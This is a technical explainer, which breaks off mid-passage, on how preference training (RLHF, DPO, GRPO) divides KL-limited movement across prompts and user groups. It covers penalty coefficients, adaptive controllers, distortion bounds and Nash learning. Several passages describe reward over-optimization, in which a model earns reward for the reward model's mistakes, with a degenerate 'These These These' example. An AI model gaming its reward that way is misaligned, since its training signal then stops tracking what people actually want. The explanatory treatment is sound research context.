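# Distributing optimization pressure unevenly across users and tasks in preference training

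## How preference training moves a model, and what limits the movement

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. People compare the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the original ChatGPT. Most RLHF recipes include a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this stage, which limits how much training can change it.

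One model serves people who write in different languages, hold different views and want help with anything from poems to tax forms. A single run of preference training can change its answers to some of them a lot and its answers to others hardly at all. Engineers can leave the distribution of these changes to the training arithmetic or set it deliberately, for example by lowering the penalty for changing the model's answers on some prompts or by giving some people's ratings more weight. Researchers have proposed quite different rules for setting it, which are easier to compare once the arithmetic is clear.

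### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a person preferred. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI paper that brought RLHF to language models, describes an early version in which labellers scored answers out of ten. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. In the final version, labellers picked the best of four answers instead, even though scores would seem to give more information.

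To turn choices into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), called the reward, and that a bigger lead makes the choice more predictable:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the first answer wins. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a score of 3 on a medical question is worth as much as a score of 3 on a joke.

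Developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to produce such scores. For each pair, training lowers −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The reward model can grade millions of answers that nobody has read, but its grade is only a proxy reward. The true reward is how good the answer is for the person concerned. Some of the gap between the two comes from the labels. In the OpenAI paper, researchers who judged the same sets of four answers agreed on the best one only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

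### Movement in nats

The model that preference training starts from is the reference model, written π_ref. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x. The usual measure of how far the two models differ on that prompt is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

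The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each half the time. If the trained model gives A 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If it always gave A, the divergence would be about 0.69 nats, the maximum in this example.

If the reference model instead gave A only 1% of the time, reaching the same 90% would take 3.8 nats, ten times as much. The same final behaviour takes more nats for people whose preferred answers the reference model seldom produced, which matters a good deal for proposals to give every group an equal number of nats.

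A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so training software estimates the KL by sampling answers from the model and averaging the difference between the two log-probabilities. It then usually averages over prompts as well. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives separate formulas for the KL on a single prompt and for its average over prompts. The average doesn't show how the movement is spread across prompts. An average of 1 nat could come from a model that moved 1 nat on every prompt, or from one that moved 10 nats on a tenth of its prompts and not at all on the rest.

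A slice is any part of the data that someone treats as a unit, such as one example, one kind of task, one language, one user or one group of users. The movement on a slice is the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' distributions over answers on that slice.

### The price of a nat

Preference training looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

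The first term is the expected reward, averaged over training prompts and the model's answers to them. The penalty strength β sets how much each nat of movement away from the reference distribution lowers the objective (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). At β = 0.5, moving one more nat improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.5.

This problem has an exact solution:

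$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

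If A's reward exceeds B's by 1 on the earlier prompt with two equally likely answers, the solution at β = 1 gives A 73% of the time and the model moves 0.11 nats. At β = 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time and the model moves 0.33 nats. At β = 0.1 it almost always gives A.

With β fixed at 0.5, the model moves 0.60 nats on a prompt where A's reward leads by 2 and 0.02 nats on a prompt where it leads by 0.2, a thirtyfold difference.

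A developer could instead cap the movement directly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) formulates the problem this way, with a KL limit that applies to each prompt separately. Capping both prompts in the example at 0.1 nats would require a β well above 0.5 for the prompt with the big lead, while the other would stay well under the cap. Capping every prompt therefore amounts to setting different values of β for different prompts.

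### Two ways to train: DPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Early RLHF approximated π* by trial and error. The model wrote answers, the reward model graded them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made small adjustments to the model based on the grade minus the KL penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) equals β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, that awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on preference pairs, known as the DPO loss:

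$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained, with adjustable parameters θ, and the other symbols are as before. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability, divided by its probability under the reference model, rises relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer.

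DPO already weights examples unevenly. It multiplies the adjustment from each pair by σ(r_rejected − r_preferred), where r, an answer's implied reward, is β log(π_θ/π_ref). When training starts, π_θ and π_ref are the same model, so every pair has weight one half. The weight drops to 0.12 once the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 2, and is 0.88 for a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

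Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward R_i. The algorithm then works out how each answer compares with its siblings:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Â_i is the advantage of answer i, and "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The loss also includes the KL penalty, which DeepSeek weighted by β = 0.04, sampling 64 answers per question. If two of eight answers are marked right and the rest wrong, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero, so the reward contributes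 nothing on that prompt and only the penalty has an effect, pulling the model back towards the reference.

### Why limit movement at all

Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for cheerful continuations of a story, without penalizing it for moving away from the original model. One continuation began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The reward model, which had been trained on ordinary prose, scored it highly.

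Preference training limits how far a model moves mainly because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of answer it learned from. A model that moves far enough starts to earn reward for the reward model's mistakes, which is known as over-optimization. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers this unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. A model that moves a long way also tends to lose abilities it had before. Korbak and colleagues add a reason that would hold even with a perfect reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best solution is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, and many uses call for more than one answer.

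The penalty doesn't determine the direction in which training moves the model, though. A bug at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Overnight, the model learned to write fluent text of the kind that labellers were instructed to rate lowest.

Some developers no longer use a KL penalty to a reference model when training for reasoning and tool use. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, lists the recent GLM-5 and Kimi models as examples. Much of that training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and these are much harder to fool than a learned reward model. Developers still usually use the KL penalty when the reward comes from human preferences.

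### One target for the average

The penalty strength did not begin as a fixed number. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different amounts of KL, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a feedback controller adjust β during training, much as a thermostat adjusts a boiler:

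$$\beta_{\text{next}} = \beta_{\text{now}}\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \frac{D}{D_{\text{goal}}} - 1 \;\text{ (held between } -20\% \text{ and } +20\%)$$

D is the KL divergence measured at the current step, D_goal is the target, and e is the relative error, limited to 20% in either direction. β rises by at most 2% per step when the model has moved too far and falls when it has moved too little. The target was 10 nats for the cheerful continuations and 6 for a task that asked for vivid description. For two summarisation tasks, the same team held β constant, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. So even at the beginning, developers did not think one setting suited every task, though they trained a separate model for each.

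A general assistant uses one model for all its tasks, but the controller measures only the average KL across them. If movement on coding questions doubles and movement on everything else shrinks enough to keep the average on target, the measured error is zero and β does not change. How the movement is divided among prompts depends on their rewards, the reference model and random variation between training runs, and the controller does not correct it.

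Controllers like this remain in use. PyTorch, a software library, documents one called *AdaptiveKLController*, which uses a single coefficient for the whole run. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), a study of reasoning models, uses a controller that multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% above a target of 0.03 and divides it by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% below. This target is not directly comparable to 6 or 10 nats, because GRPO's loss averages the KL over the tokens, or word fragments, of an answer, while Ziegler and colleagues counted it over a whole continuation. A small fixed β does not control even the average KL, but according to Lambert it is the more common practice today. The open-instruct codebase, for example, uses 0.05.

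### What "pressure" can mean, and how to change it

Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes the model on a slice of the data, such as one group of users or tasks. People measure it by the penalty they set, the learning signal the slice receives, or how far the model moves on that slice. These measures can give very different results.

Prompts trained with the same settings can receive different amounts of learning signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a GRPO experiment that used the same recipe for all prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and discarded any group whose answers all got the same mark. Prompts labelled easy contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run, learnable ones to 3.13, and those with the hardest label to 2.14. The KL penalty also doesn't fully determine how far a model moves. In one public run that Lambert reproduces, β was zero throughout,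 yet the KL rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. The OpenAI runs with different seeds moved by different amounts despite having the same penalty and task. A claim that two groups received "the same training" therefore means little unless it specifies which quantity was the same.

A developer can change the pressure on one slice in several ways, most directly by setting a separate β for it.

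In theory, scaling the reward has the same effect as changing β, because the solution depends only on r/β. Doubling the rewards on a slice is equivalent to halving its β. This doesn't work under GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's own rewards, so doubling all of those rewards leaves the advantages unchanged.

As a side effect, that division gives different questions different weights in the objective, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if k of G answers are right, the update on that prompt is proportional to √(k(G−k))/G, which is largest when half the answers are right. By this formula, a prompt with one right answer in eight gets 66% of the update that an evenly split prompt gets, other things being equal. Without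 the division, it would get 44%.

People usually start by weighting a slice more heavily or showing its examples more often. In theory this may have no effect, because counting a prompt twice doubles both its reward and its penalty, leaving the ideal answer unchanged. It works in practice because training stops early and all slices share one set of parameters, so more of the conflicts between slices are resolved in favor of the one that appears more often. Extra weight also works if it applies only to the reward, which is equivalent to lowering β for that slice. When two groups send the same prompt but want opposite answers, the group weight (how much each group's reward counts in the objective) determines which group's preference the model follows.

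A developer who samples the same number of answers for every prompt is deciding which prompts the model will learn from, probably without meaning to. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt the model gets right half the time needs 11 answers to deliver 95% of the learning signal that an unlimited number would give, while a prompt it gets right 5% of the time needs 69. With eight answers, a common choice, the easier prompt delivers 93% of its signal and the harder one 54%. On Big-Math, a collection of some 216,000 problems, they find that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so give no signal.

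None of these controls comes with a rule for using it. The usual defaults, one β and one group size for everything, still divide the movement among tasks and people, but in a way that nobody chose. How to divide it remains an open question when a model can move only so far from where it started.

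## One penalty for everyone

The simplest way to divide a limited amount of movement is to penalize it equally everywhere. A developer picks one penalty coefficient, β, applies it to every prompt and every person, and lets the rewards determine where the model moves. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the objective in most practical implementations. There is also a good argument for using a single penalty, and treating groups differently means giving something up.

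### The most reward for a given amount of movement

Suppose a developer will accept a certain average KL, K, across all prompts and wants the highest average proxy reward. Slice g makes up a share w_g of the prompts, and R_g(K_g) is the highest reward the model can earn on that slice by moving K_g nats. The problem is then

$$\max \sum_g w_g R_g(K_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g w_g K_g = K$$

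Within a slice, the solution already given for a single β achieves the highest reward possible with a KL of K_g nats, provided β_g is chosen to give that KL. This solution maximises reward minus β_g times KL, so no other distribution with the same KL can have a higher reward.

How much reward does one more nat buy? The answer follows from identities that Dymetman (2026) collects in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Lower β_g slightly, so that 1/β_g rises by a small amount δ. The expected reward on the slice rises by Var(r) × δ, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward across the model's answers. The KL rises by Var(r) × δ/β_g. Dividing one by the other gives

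$$\frac{dR_g}{dK_g} = \beta_g$$

So β_g is the reward that the last nat adds on slice g. Returns diminish because β_g has to fall for the slice to move further. If two slices of equal size have β values of 0.76 and 0.19, taking 0.01 nats from the slice at 0.19 lowers its reward by about 0.0019, and adding them to the slice at 0.76 raises its reward by about 0.0076. Such transfers keep increasing total reward until every slice has the same β.

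*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that a model π scores exactly β × KL(π‖π*) below the optimum π* on the penalised objective. If π and π* have the same total KL divergence from the reference model, their penalties are equal, so the whole shortfall is lost reward. This result holds for any number of prompts because, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, the full objective is an average of separate problems, one per prompt.

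A single β is also practical because the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The resulting model doesn't depend on where the boundaries between groups fall, whereas a rule of "equal nats for each group" gives a different model if someone splits one group in two.

The average KL is a reasonable quantity to hold fixed. It equals the KL between the two models' joint distributions of prompts and answers, so it measures how easily an observer could tell from a randomly chosen exchange which model wrote the answer.

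The proof is about proxy reward, though, and it gives a point of reward equal weight on every slice. It also assumes that training can change the model on one slice without affecting the others, which is doubtful when all slices share parameters.

### A separate β is a group weight

Since the best distribution depends only on r/β, giving one group its own penalty β_g is the same as keeping the common β and multiplying that group's reward by a weight m_g, as long as slices do not interact. The weight is

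$$m_g = \frac{\beta}{\beta_g}$$

Halving the penalty for one group has the same effect as deciding that those users' reward matters twice as much, even if a developer describes the lower penalty as a technical setting meant, perhaps, to help training on a difficult language.

Using a common β also involves the value judgement that a point of proxy reward is worth the same to everyone. This is hard to check, because a small gap between two scores can come from people who care little or from people who care a lot but choose inconsistently.

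The equivalence no longer holds when two groups send the same prompt and the model can't tell them apart. Both groups then get the same distribution of answers, so a group weight still has an effect, but the penalty can't be set separately for each group.

### The same price buys different distances

Equal prices don't produce equal movement. For small changes, the movement on a prompt is approximately

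$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta^2}$$

where Var(r) is now the variance of the reward across the reference model's answers. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives the exact rate behind this: as 1/β rises from zero, the KL grows at a rate of (1/β) × Var(r), with the variance taken over the model's answers at that point. If the variance stays roughly constant, adding up the growth gives the formula. A prompt on which the reference model's answers all score alike hardly moves at any reasonable price.

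In this example, two groups of equal size send different prompts. Each prompt has two answers, which the reference model gives equally often. The preferred answer scores 1 in the wide-gap group and 0.25 in the narrow-gap group, and the other answer scores 0 in both. The table compares using a common β with giving each group the same number of nats, with the same total number of nats in both cases. Each cell lists the wide-gap group first.

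| | β | Preferred answer's share | Movement (nats) | Reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | none | 50%, 50% | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.125 | 0.63 |
| One penalty | 0.5, 0.5 | 88%, 62% | 0.33, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.16 | 1.04 |
| Equal movement | 0.76, 0.19 | 79%, 79% | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.79, 0.20 | 0.99 |

With one penalty, the wide-gap group receives more than nine-tenths of the movement. The variance formula predicts 0.031 nats for the narrow-gap group, close to the exact 0.030. For the wide-gap group it predicts 0.50 nats, which is higher than the exact 0.33 because the variance shrinks as the model puts more of its probability on one answer.

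Equal movement lowers the total reward by 0.049, about 12% of what training had gained over the reference model. The exact shortfall rule gives the same number, because the two distributions in the bottom row lie a total of 0.098 nats from those in the row above, and 0.5 × 0.098 is 0.049. The narrow-gap group's gain from training more than doubles, from 0.03 to 0.07, while the wide-gap group's falls from 0.38 to 0.29. This is equivalent to weighting the narrow-gap group's reward four times as heavily as the other group's.

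The efficiency argument for a common β is right, but in this example the gain is fairly small, and nearly all of it goes to one group. How much a developer would lose by departing from a common β depends on how much the reward gaps differ between groups. If the gaps are identical, a common β already produces equal movement, so a developer who wants equal movement loses nothing.

The formula also applies to rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. If the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the model moves about five times as far on a prompt it gets right half the time as on one it gets right 5% of the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on movement, using the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference model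 to the optimal one. This is an approximation, not a bound, and it can overshoot. At p = 0.5 and β = 0.5 it gives 0.50 nats, while the paper's exact expression gives 0.43.

### GRPO's hidden penalties

A developer who sets one β in GRPO does not get one price. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards on that prompt, σ_r. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with large groups of sampled answers, this amounts to using an effective penalty of

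$$\beta_{\text{effective}} = \beta\,\sigma_r$$

on each prompt. Where rewards differ a lot, movement becomes expensive, and where they differ little, it becomes cheap. In the two-group example the standard deviations at the start are 0.5 and 0.125. If they stayed fixed, a nominal β of 1.51 would produce effective penalties of 0.76 and 0.19, which is precisely the equal-movement row of the table. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) finds the same for right-or-wrong rewards. After the division, the movement on every prompt is 1/(2β²) to a first approximation, whatever the pass rate, as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

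In real training the standard deviation doesn't stay fixed. As the model comes to favour one answer, the rewards it samples vary less, σ_r falls, and the effective penalty falls with it. Vojnovic and Yun work out where this process settles for a prompt with two possible answers. For large groups, the better answer's final share is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{2\beta^2 p_a + 1 + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 p_a(1-p_a)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

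where p_a is its share under the reference model. The size of the reward gap appears nowhere in this. At β = 0.5 both groups in the example would end with their preferred answer 95% of the time. At DeepSeek's setting of β = 0.04, even an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time would end up at 99.8%, if it scores higher by any amount at all. (Their analysis leaves out the clipping that limits each GRPO update, and assumes that training runs until it settles.)

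With two sampled answers per prompt, the division leaves only the sign of the difference, +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. The effect is less simple in groups of intermediate size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward that includes a bonus for diversity, so that training should settle on a mixture of two answers. With four samples per prompt and no division, one answer's share should settle at 87.5%. With the division, the calculated share is 68.6%, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained that way ended at 69.5%. The size of the shift rises and falls irregularly as the number of samples grows.

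The division also changes what GRPO maximises. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO maximises the plain average success rate without the division, but with it maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on each prompt. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising a success rate from 5% to 6% counts for more than twice as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. Because standard GRPO doesn't maximise the plain average, the efficiency argument for a common β doesn't apply to it.

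None of this proves that the division is a mistake. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as a way to adapt the size of each update to the local curvature of the objective, which differs from prompt to prompt. The choice may also make little difference to headline scores. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems for 80 steps. The standard recipe reached an accuracy of 0.526. A version without the division, which also handled answer length differently, reached 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds, a difference no larger than the spread between seeds. But this was a short run of a small model, and average accuracy would not reveal a change in which prompts improved.

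A developer can rescale advantages while keeping the penalty's weight relative to reward the same for every prompt by dividing them all by one standard deviation computed across all prompts. Some methods for personalised training instead use the spread of a group's past rewards, which gives each group its own penalty weight.

### Does the average user benefit?

The case for a common β depends on the assumption that average proxy reward tracks how much users benefit from the model. Ordinary RLHF trains one reward model on pooled comparisons from people who disagree with one another. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how badly this can fail the average user, leaving aside the worst-off.

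In their model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1. A user who compares answers x and y picks x with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), where κ is the choice sharpness, which measures how reliably people pick the answer with the higher utility. They suggest a value of about 4.6, at which someone picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time. A training method's distortion is the best average utility that any model within the KL limit could deliver, divided by the average utility that the method's model delivers. This ratio is calculated for the worst possible population of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get half of the achievable average utility.

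Some loss is unavoidable because a person's chance of voting for an answer does not rise in proportion to how much they gain from it. At κ = 4.6, a person who gains 1 from an answer votes for it 99% of the time, 49 percentage points above a coin toss. A person who gains 0.1 votes for it 61.3% of the time, 11.3 points above. Ten people who each gain 0.1 gain as much in total as one person who gains 1, but together they shift the tally by 113 points, compared with 49 for the one person.

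Gölz and colleagues turn this into a population that no method can handle. About 2.3% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The rest give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.01. Every pair of answers then splits the vote evenly, so the data contain no trace of which answer is special. Yet its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other answer. With many answers to choose from, a method can only guess. In general, if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

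$$C = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about 2.34 at κ = 4.6 and close to κ/2 when κ is large. The bounds for particular methods are as follows.

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | C, the best possible | C, the best possible |
| RLHF and DPO | At most C² (5.5 at κ = 4.6); at least about κ when κ is large | Can grow exponentially with κ |

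The distortion of RLHF with a KL limit has no upper bound if the two answers in each comparison are drawn in a correlated way, for example if certain answers nearly always appear together.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning, a method from 2024, uses the margin between two answers instead of a score for each one. The margin is the share of comparisons the first answer wins against the second, minus the share it loses. In the game behind the method, two players each choose a model within the KL limit. Each model produces an answer, and a player's payoff is the margin of their model's answer over the other's. The goal is a model that no permitted rival beats on average. Without the KL limit, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, where the "lottery" is the model's probability distribution over answers.

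The guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. The game is symmetric, so a player who plays optimally at least breaks even against every permitted rival. One of those rivals is the model with the highest average utility, π_best, so the Nash model wins at least half of its comparisons against it. Gölz and colleagues then bound the S-shaped choice curve with straight lines, which turns a statement about win rates into one about average utilities:

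$$0 \le \kappa\left(\tfrac14\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - \ell\,U(\pi_{\text{best}})\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac12}{\kappa}$$

Here U is average utility, 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is σ's average slope between 0 and κ. Rearranging shows that the Nash model achieves at least 4ℓ times the best possible utility, or 43% of it at κ = 4.6. The proof uses KL only to ensure that the permitted models form a closed convex set, so the guarantee would also hold for other common measures of distance.

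Vojnovic and Yun find that with two answers per prompt, GRPO's reward term matches the one in Nash learning, apart from constants. But GRPO lacks the guarantee if its rewards come from a pooled reward model, because the answer that model ranks higher then wins each pair, regardless of what share of users would have chosen it.

### How RLHF can waste its KL budget

The exponential result for RLHF relies on a construction with three answers, A, B and C. The numbers below follow Gölz and colleagues' method, with κ = 4.6 and a minority of 5%.

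| Answer | Utility to the 95% majority | Utility to the 5% minority | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | |

C is the best answer by far, and A is much better than B. Users pick A over B about 70% of the time in a direct comparison. Suppose the data collectors show C a thousand times as often as A or B. Nearly all the reward model's data about A and B then comes from comparisons with C. Both usually lose, but B loses slightly less often because the minority almost always picks it over C, while the majority loves C so much that their mild liking for A rarely leads them to choose it over C. A single score per answer can't fit all three win rates at once. The fitted scores match the common comparisons but get the rare one between A and B wrong, giving B a reward about 0.16 higher than A's.

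Without a KL limit this mistake is harmless, since C has the highest reward and the model learns to give C. The mistake matters when KL divergence is limited to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the reference model splits its answers evenly between A and B and almost never gives C. Raising C to a useful share would far exceed that limit. Moving from an even split to giving the same answer nearly every time stays within it, and RLHF moves the model to B. Average utility is then 0.05, when moving to A under the same limit would have given 0.21, so the loss is a factor of 4.1. With a higher κ, a smaller minority is enough to tip the scores, and the factor grows exponentially.

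A loss this large requires an extraordinary reference model. If C appears even once in a trillion reference answers, its reward is high enough for RLHF to use part of the allowed movement on it, and at these numbers the loss shrinks to a factor of about 2.0. The loss also depends on the developer capping movement instead of penalising it. Under a cap, movement carries no penalty until the model reaches the limit, so training goes all the way to the limit for a lead of 0.16. If C is rare enough to ignore, a penalty of β = 0.5 would raise B only from 50% to 58%, and the best model with equally little movement would deliver about 21% more utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that for any cap, some β gives the same result, but here that β would have to be very low.

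Their results also depend on other assumptions. They analyse one prompt at a time and let the model adopt any distribution of answers to it, so what it learns on one prompt doesn't affect another. They assume that everyone has the same κ, that the amount of data grows without limit, and that one person's utility of 0.5 means the same as another's, so utilities can be added up. Distortion also describes the worst possible population, which may be nothing like the people who use a chatbot.

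The analysis by Gölz and colleagues undermines the link between proxy reward and the average user's utility. It concerns a single prompt, so it doesn't compare a common β with separate ones. Changing β wouldn't fix the example above, because β sets how far the model moves and the problem is the direction it moves in. Nash learning corrects the direction and keeps one KL limit for everybody. A developer could accept everything they prove and still use the same β for all users.

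### Replies and extensions

The main reply is *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab, who co-wrote the original result. They analyse RLHF with a cap on the size of rewards and trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. In what they call a representative regime of the penalty, the distortion grows in proportion to κB, apart from logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is proportional to κ, which is the best possible up to a constant. In their plain-language summary, they call the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

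This is a substantial defence of ordinary RLHF. It also gives developers a practical reason to have people compare answers sampled from the reference model itself, instead of reusing comparisons of other models' answers. But "optimal up to a constant" could still mean losing several times as much as Nash learning does, and even the optimal distortion of 2.34 would be a serious loss if real populations came anywhere near the worst case.

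*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats maximising average utility as only one of several aims a developer could pursue over the same set of possible outcomes. Others include limiting harm and removing labellers' incentive to misreport their preferences.

A group of users can also get very little even when the average is good, and Nash learning's guarantee covers only the population as a whole. Suppose half of users get utility 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half have the opposite preference. Any model that treats everyone alike gives an average utility of 0.5, however it was trained, while a model given each user's type could reach 1.

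*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound C to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. Its algorithm, GLHF, gives users different distributions of answers depending on their groups, and keeps each distribution within the same KL limit around one reference model. Each user supplies one comparison. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

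They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the result on held-out ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst-case bound at κ = 4.6, though choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among all the answers a language model could write. The improvement also depends on how well group membership predicts preferences. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the model to serve it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If membership doesn't help predict what people want, no algorithm can guarantee better than C, and treating users differently doesn't help in the worst case.

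## Setting the penalty by how informative each example is

The argument for a single β takes the reward as given and considers only how far the model should move to increase it. But the model also has to learn what people want, and some preference pairs are more informative than others. It learns little from a pair in which one answer is helpful and the other is gibberish, but it may learn a lot from two competent answers that differ in one respect. Several research groups have concluded that β should depend on the example, though they disagree about whether it should be lower or higher for pairs with the most similar answers.

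### Lower β for close pairs

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) began with two versions of HH, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. The low-gap version kept the original pairs, in which both answers are fairly good. For the high-gap version, they replaced each rejected answer with one from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They then ran DPO at several values of β and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones.

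Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33% when it was trained on low-gap data, but raising β tended to help with high-gap data. Wu and colleagues argue that low-gap pairs carry useful information, so training should let the model change a lot in response to them, while a low β on high-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

However, the experiment varied more than the gap. All the rejected answers in the high-gap version came from one small model, so DPO could lower its loss by making that model's style less likely. The experiment also compared whole datasets, each trained with one β, rather than different values of β within the same dataset.

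To adjust β during training, Wu and colleagues needed a measure of closeness. They used the reward margin implied by the model itself. Let h be the log-ratio margin, which is how much further the model has moved towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one:

$$h = \log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The implied reward margin of pair i is M_i = β₀h_i, where β₀ is a baseline penalty, usually 0.1. The natural rule is then

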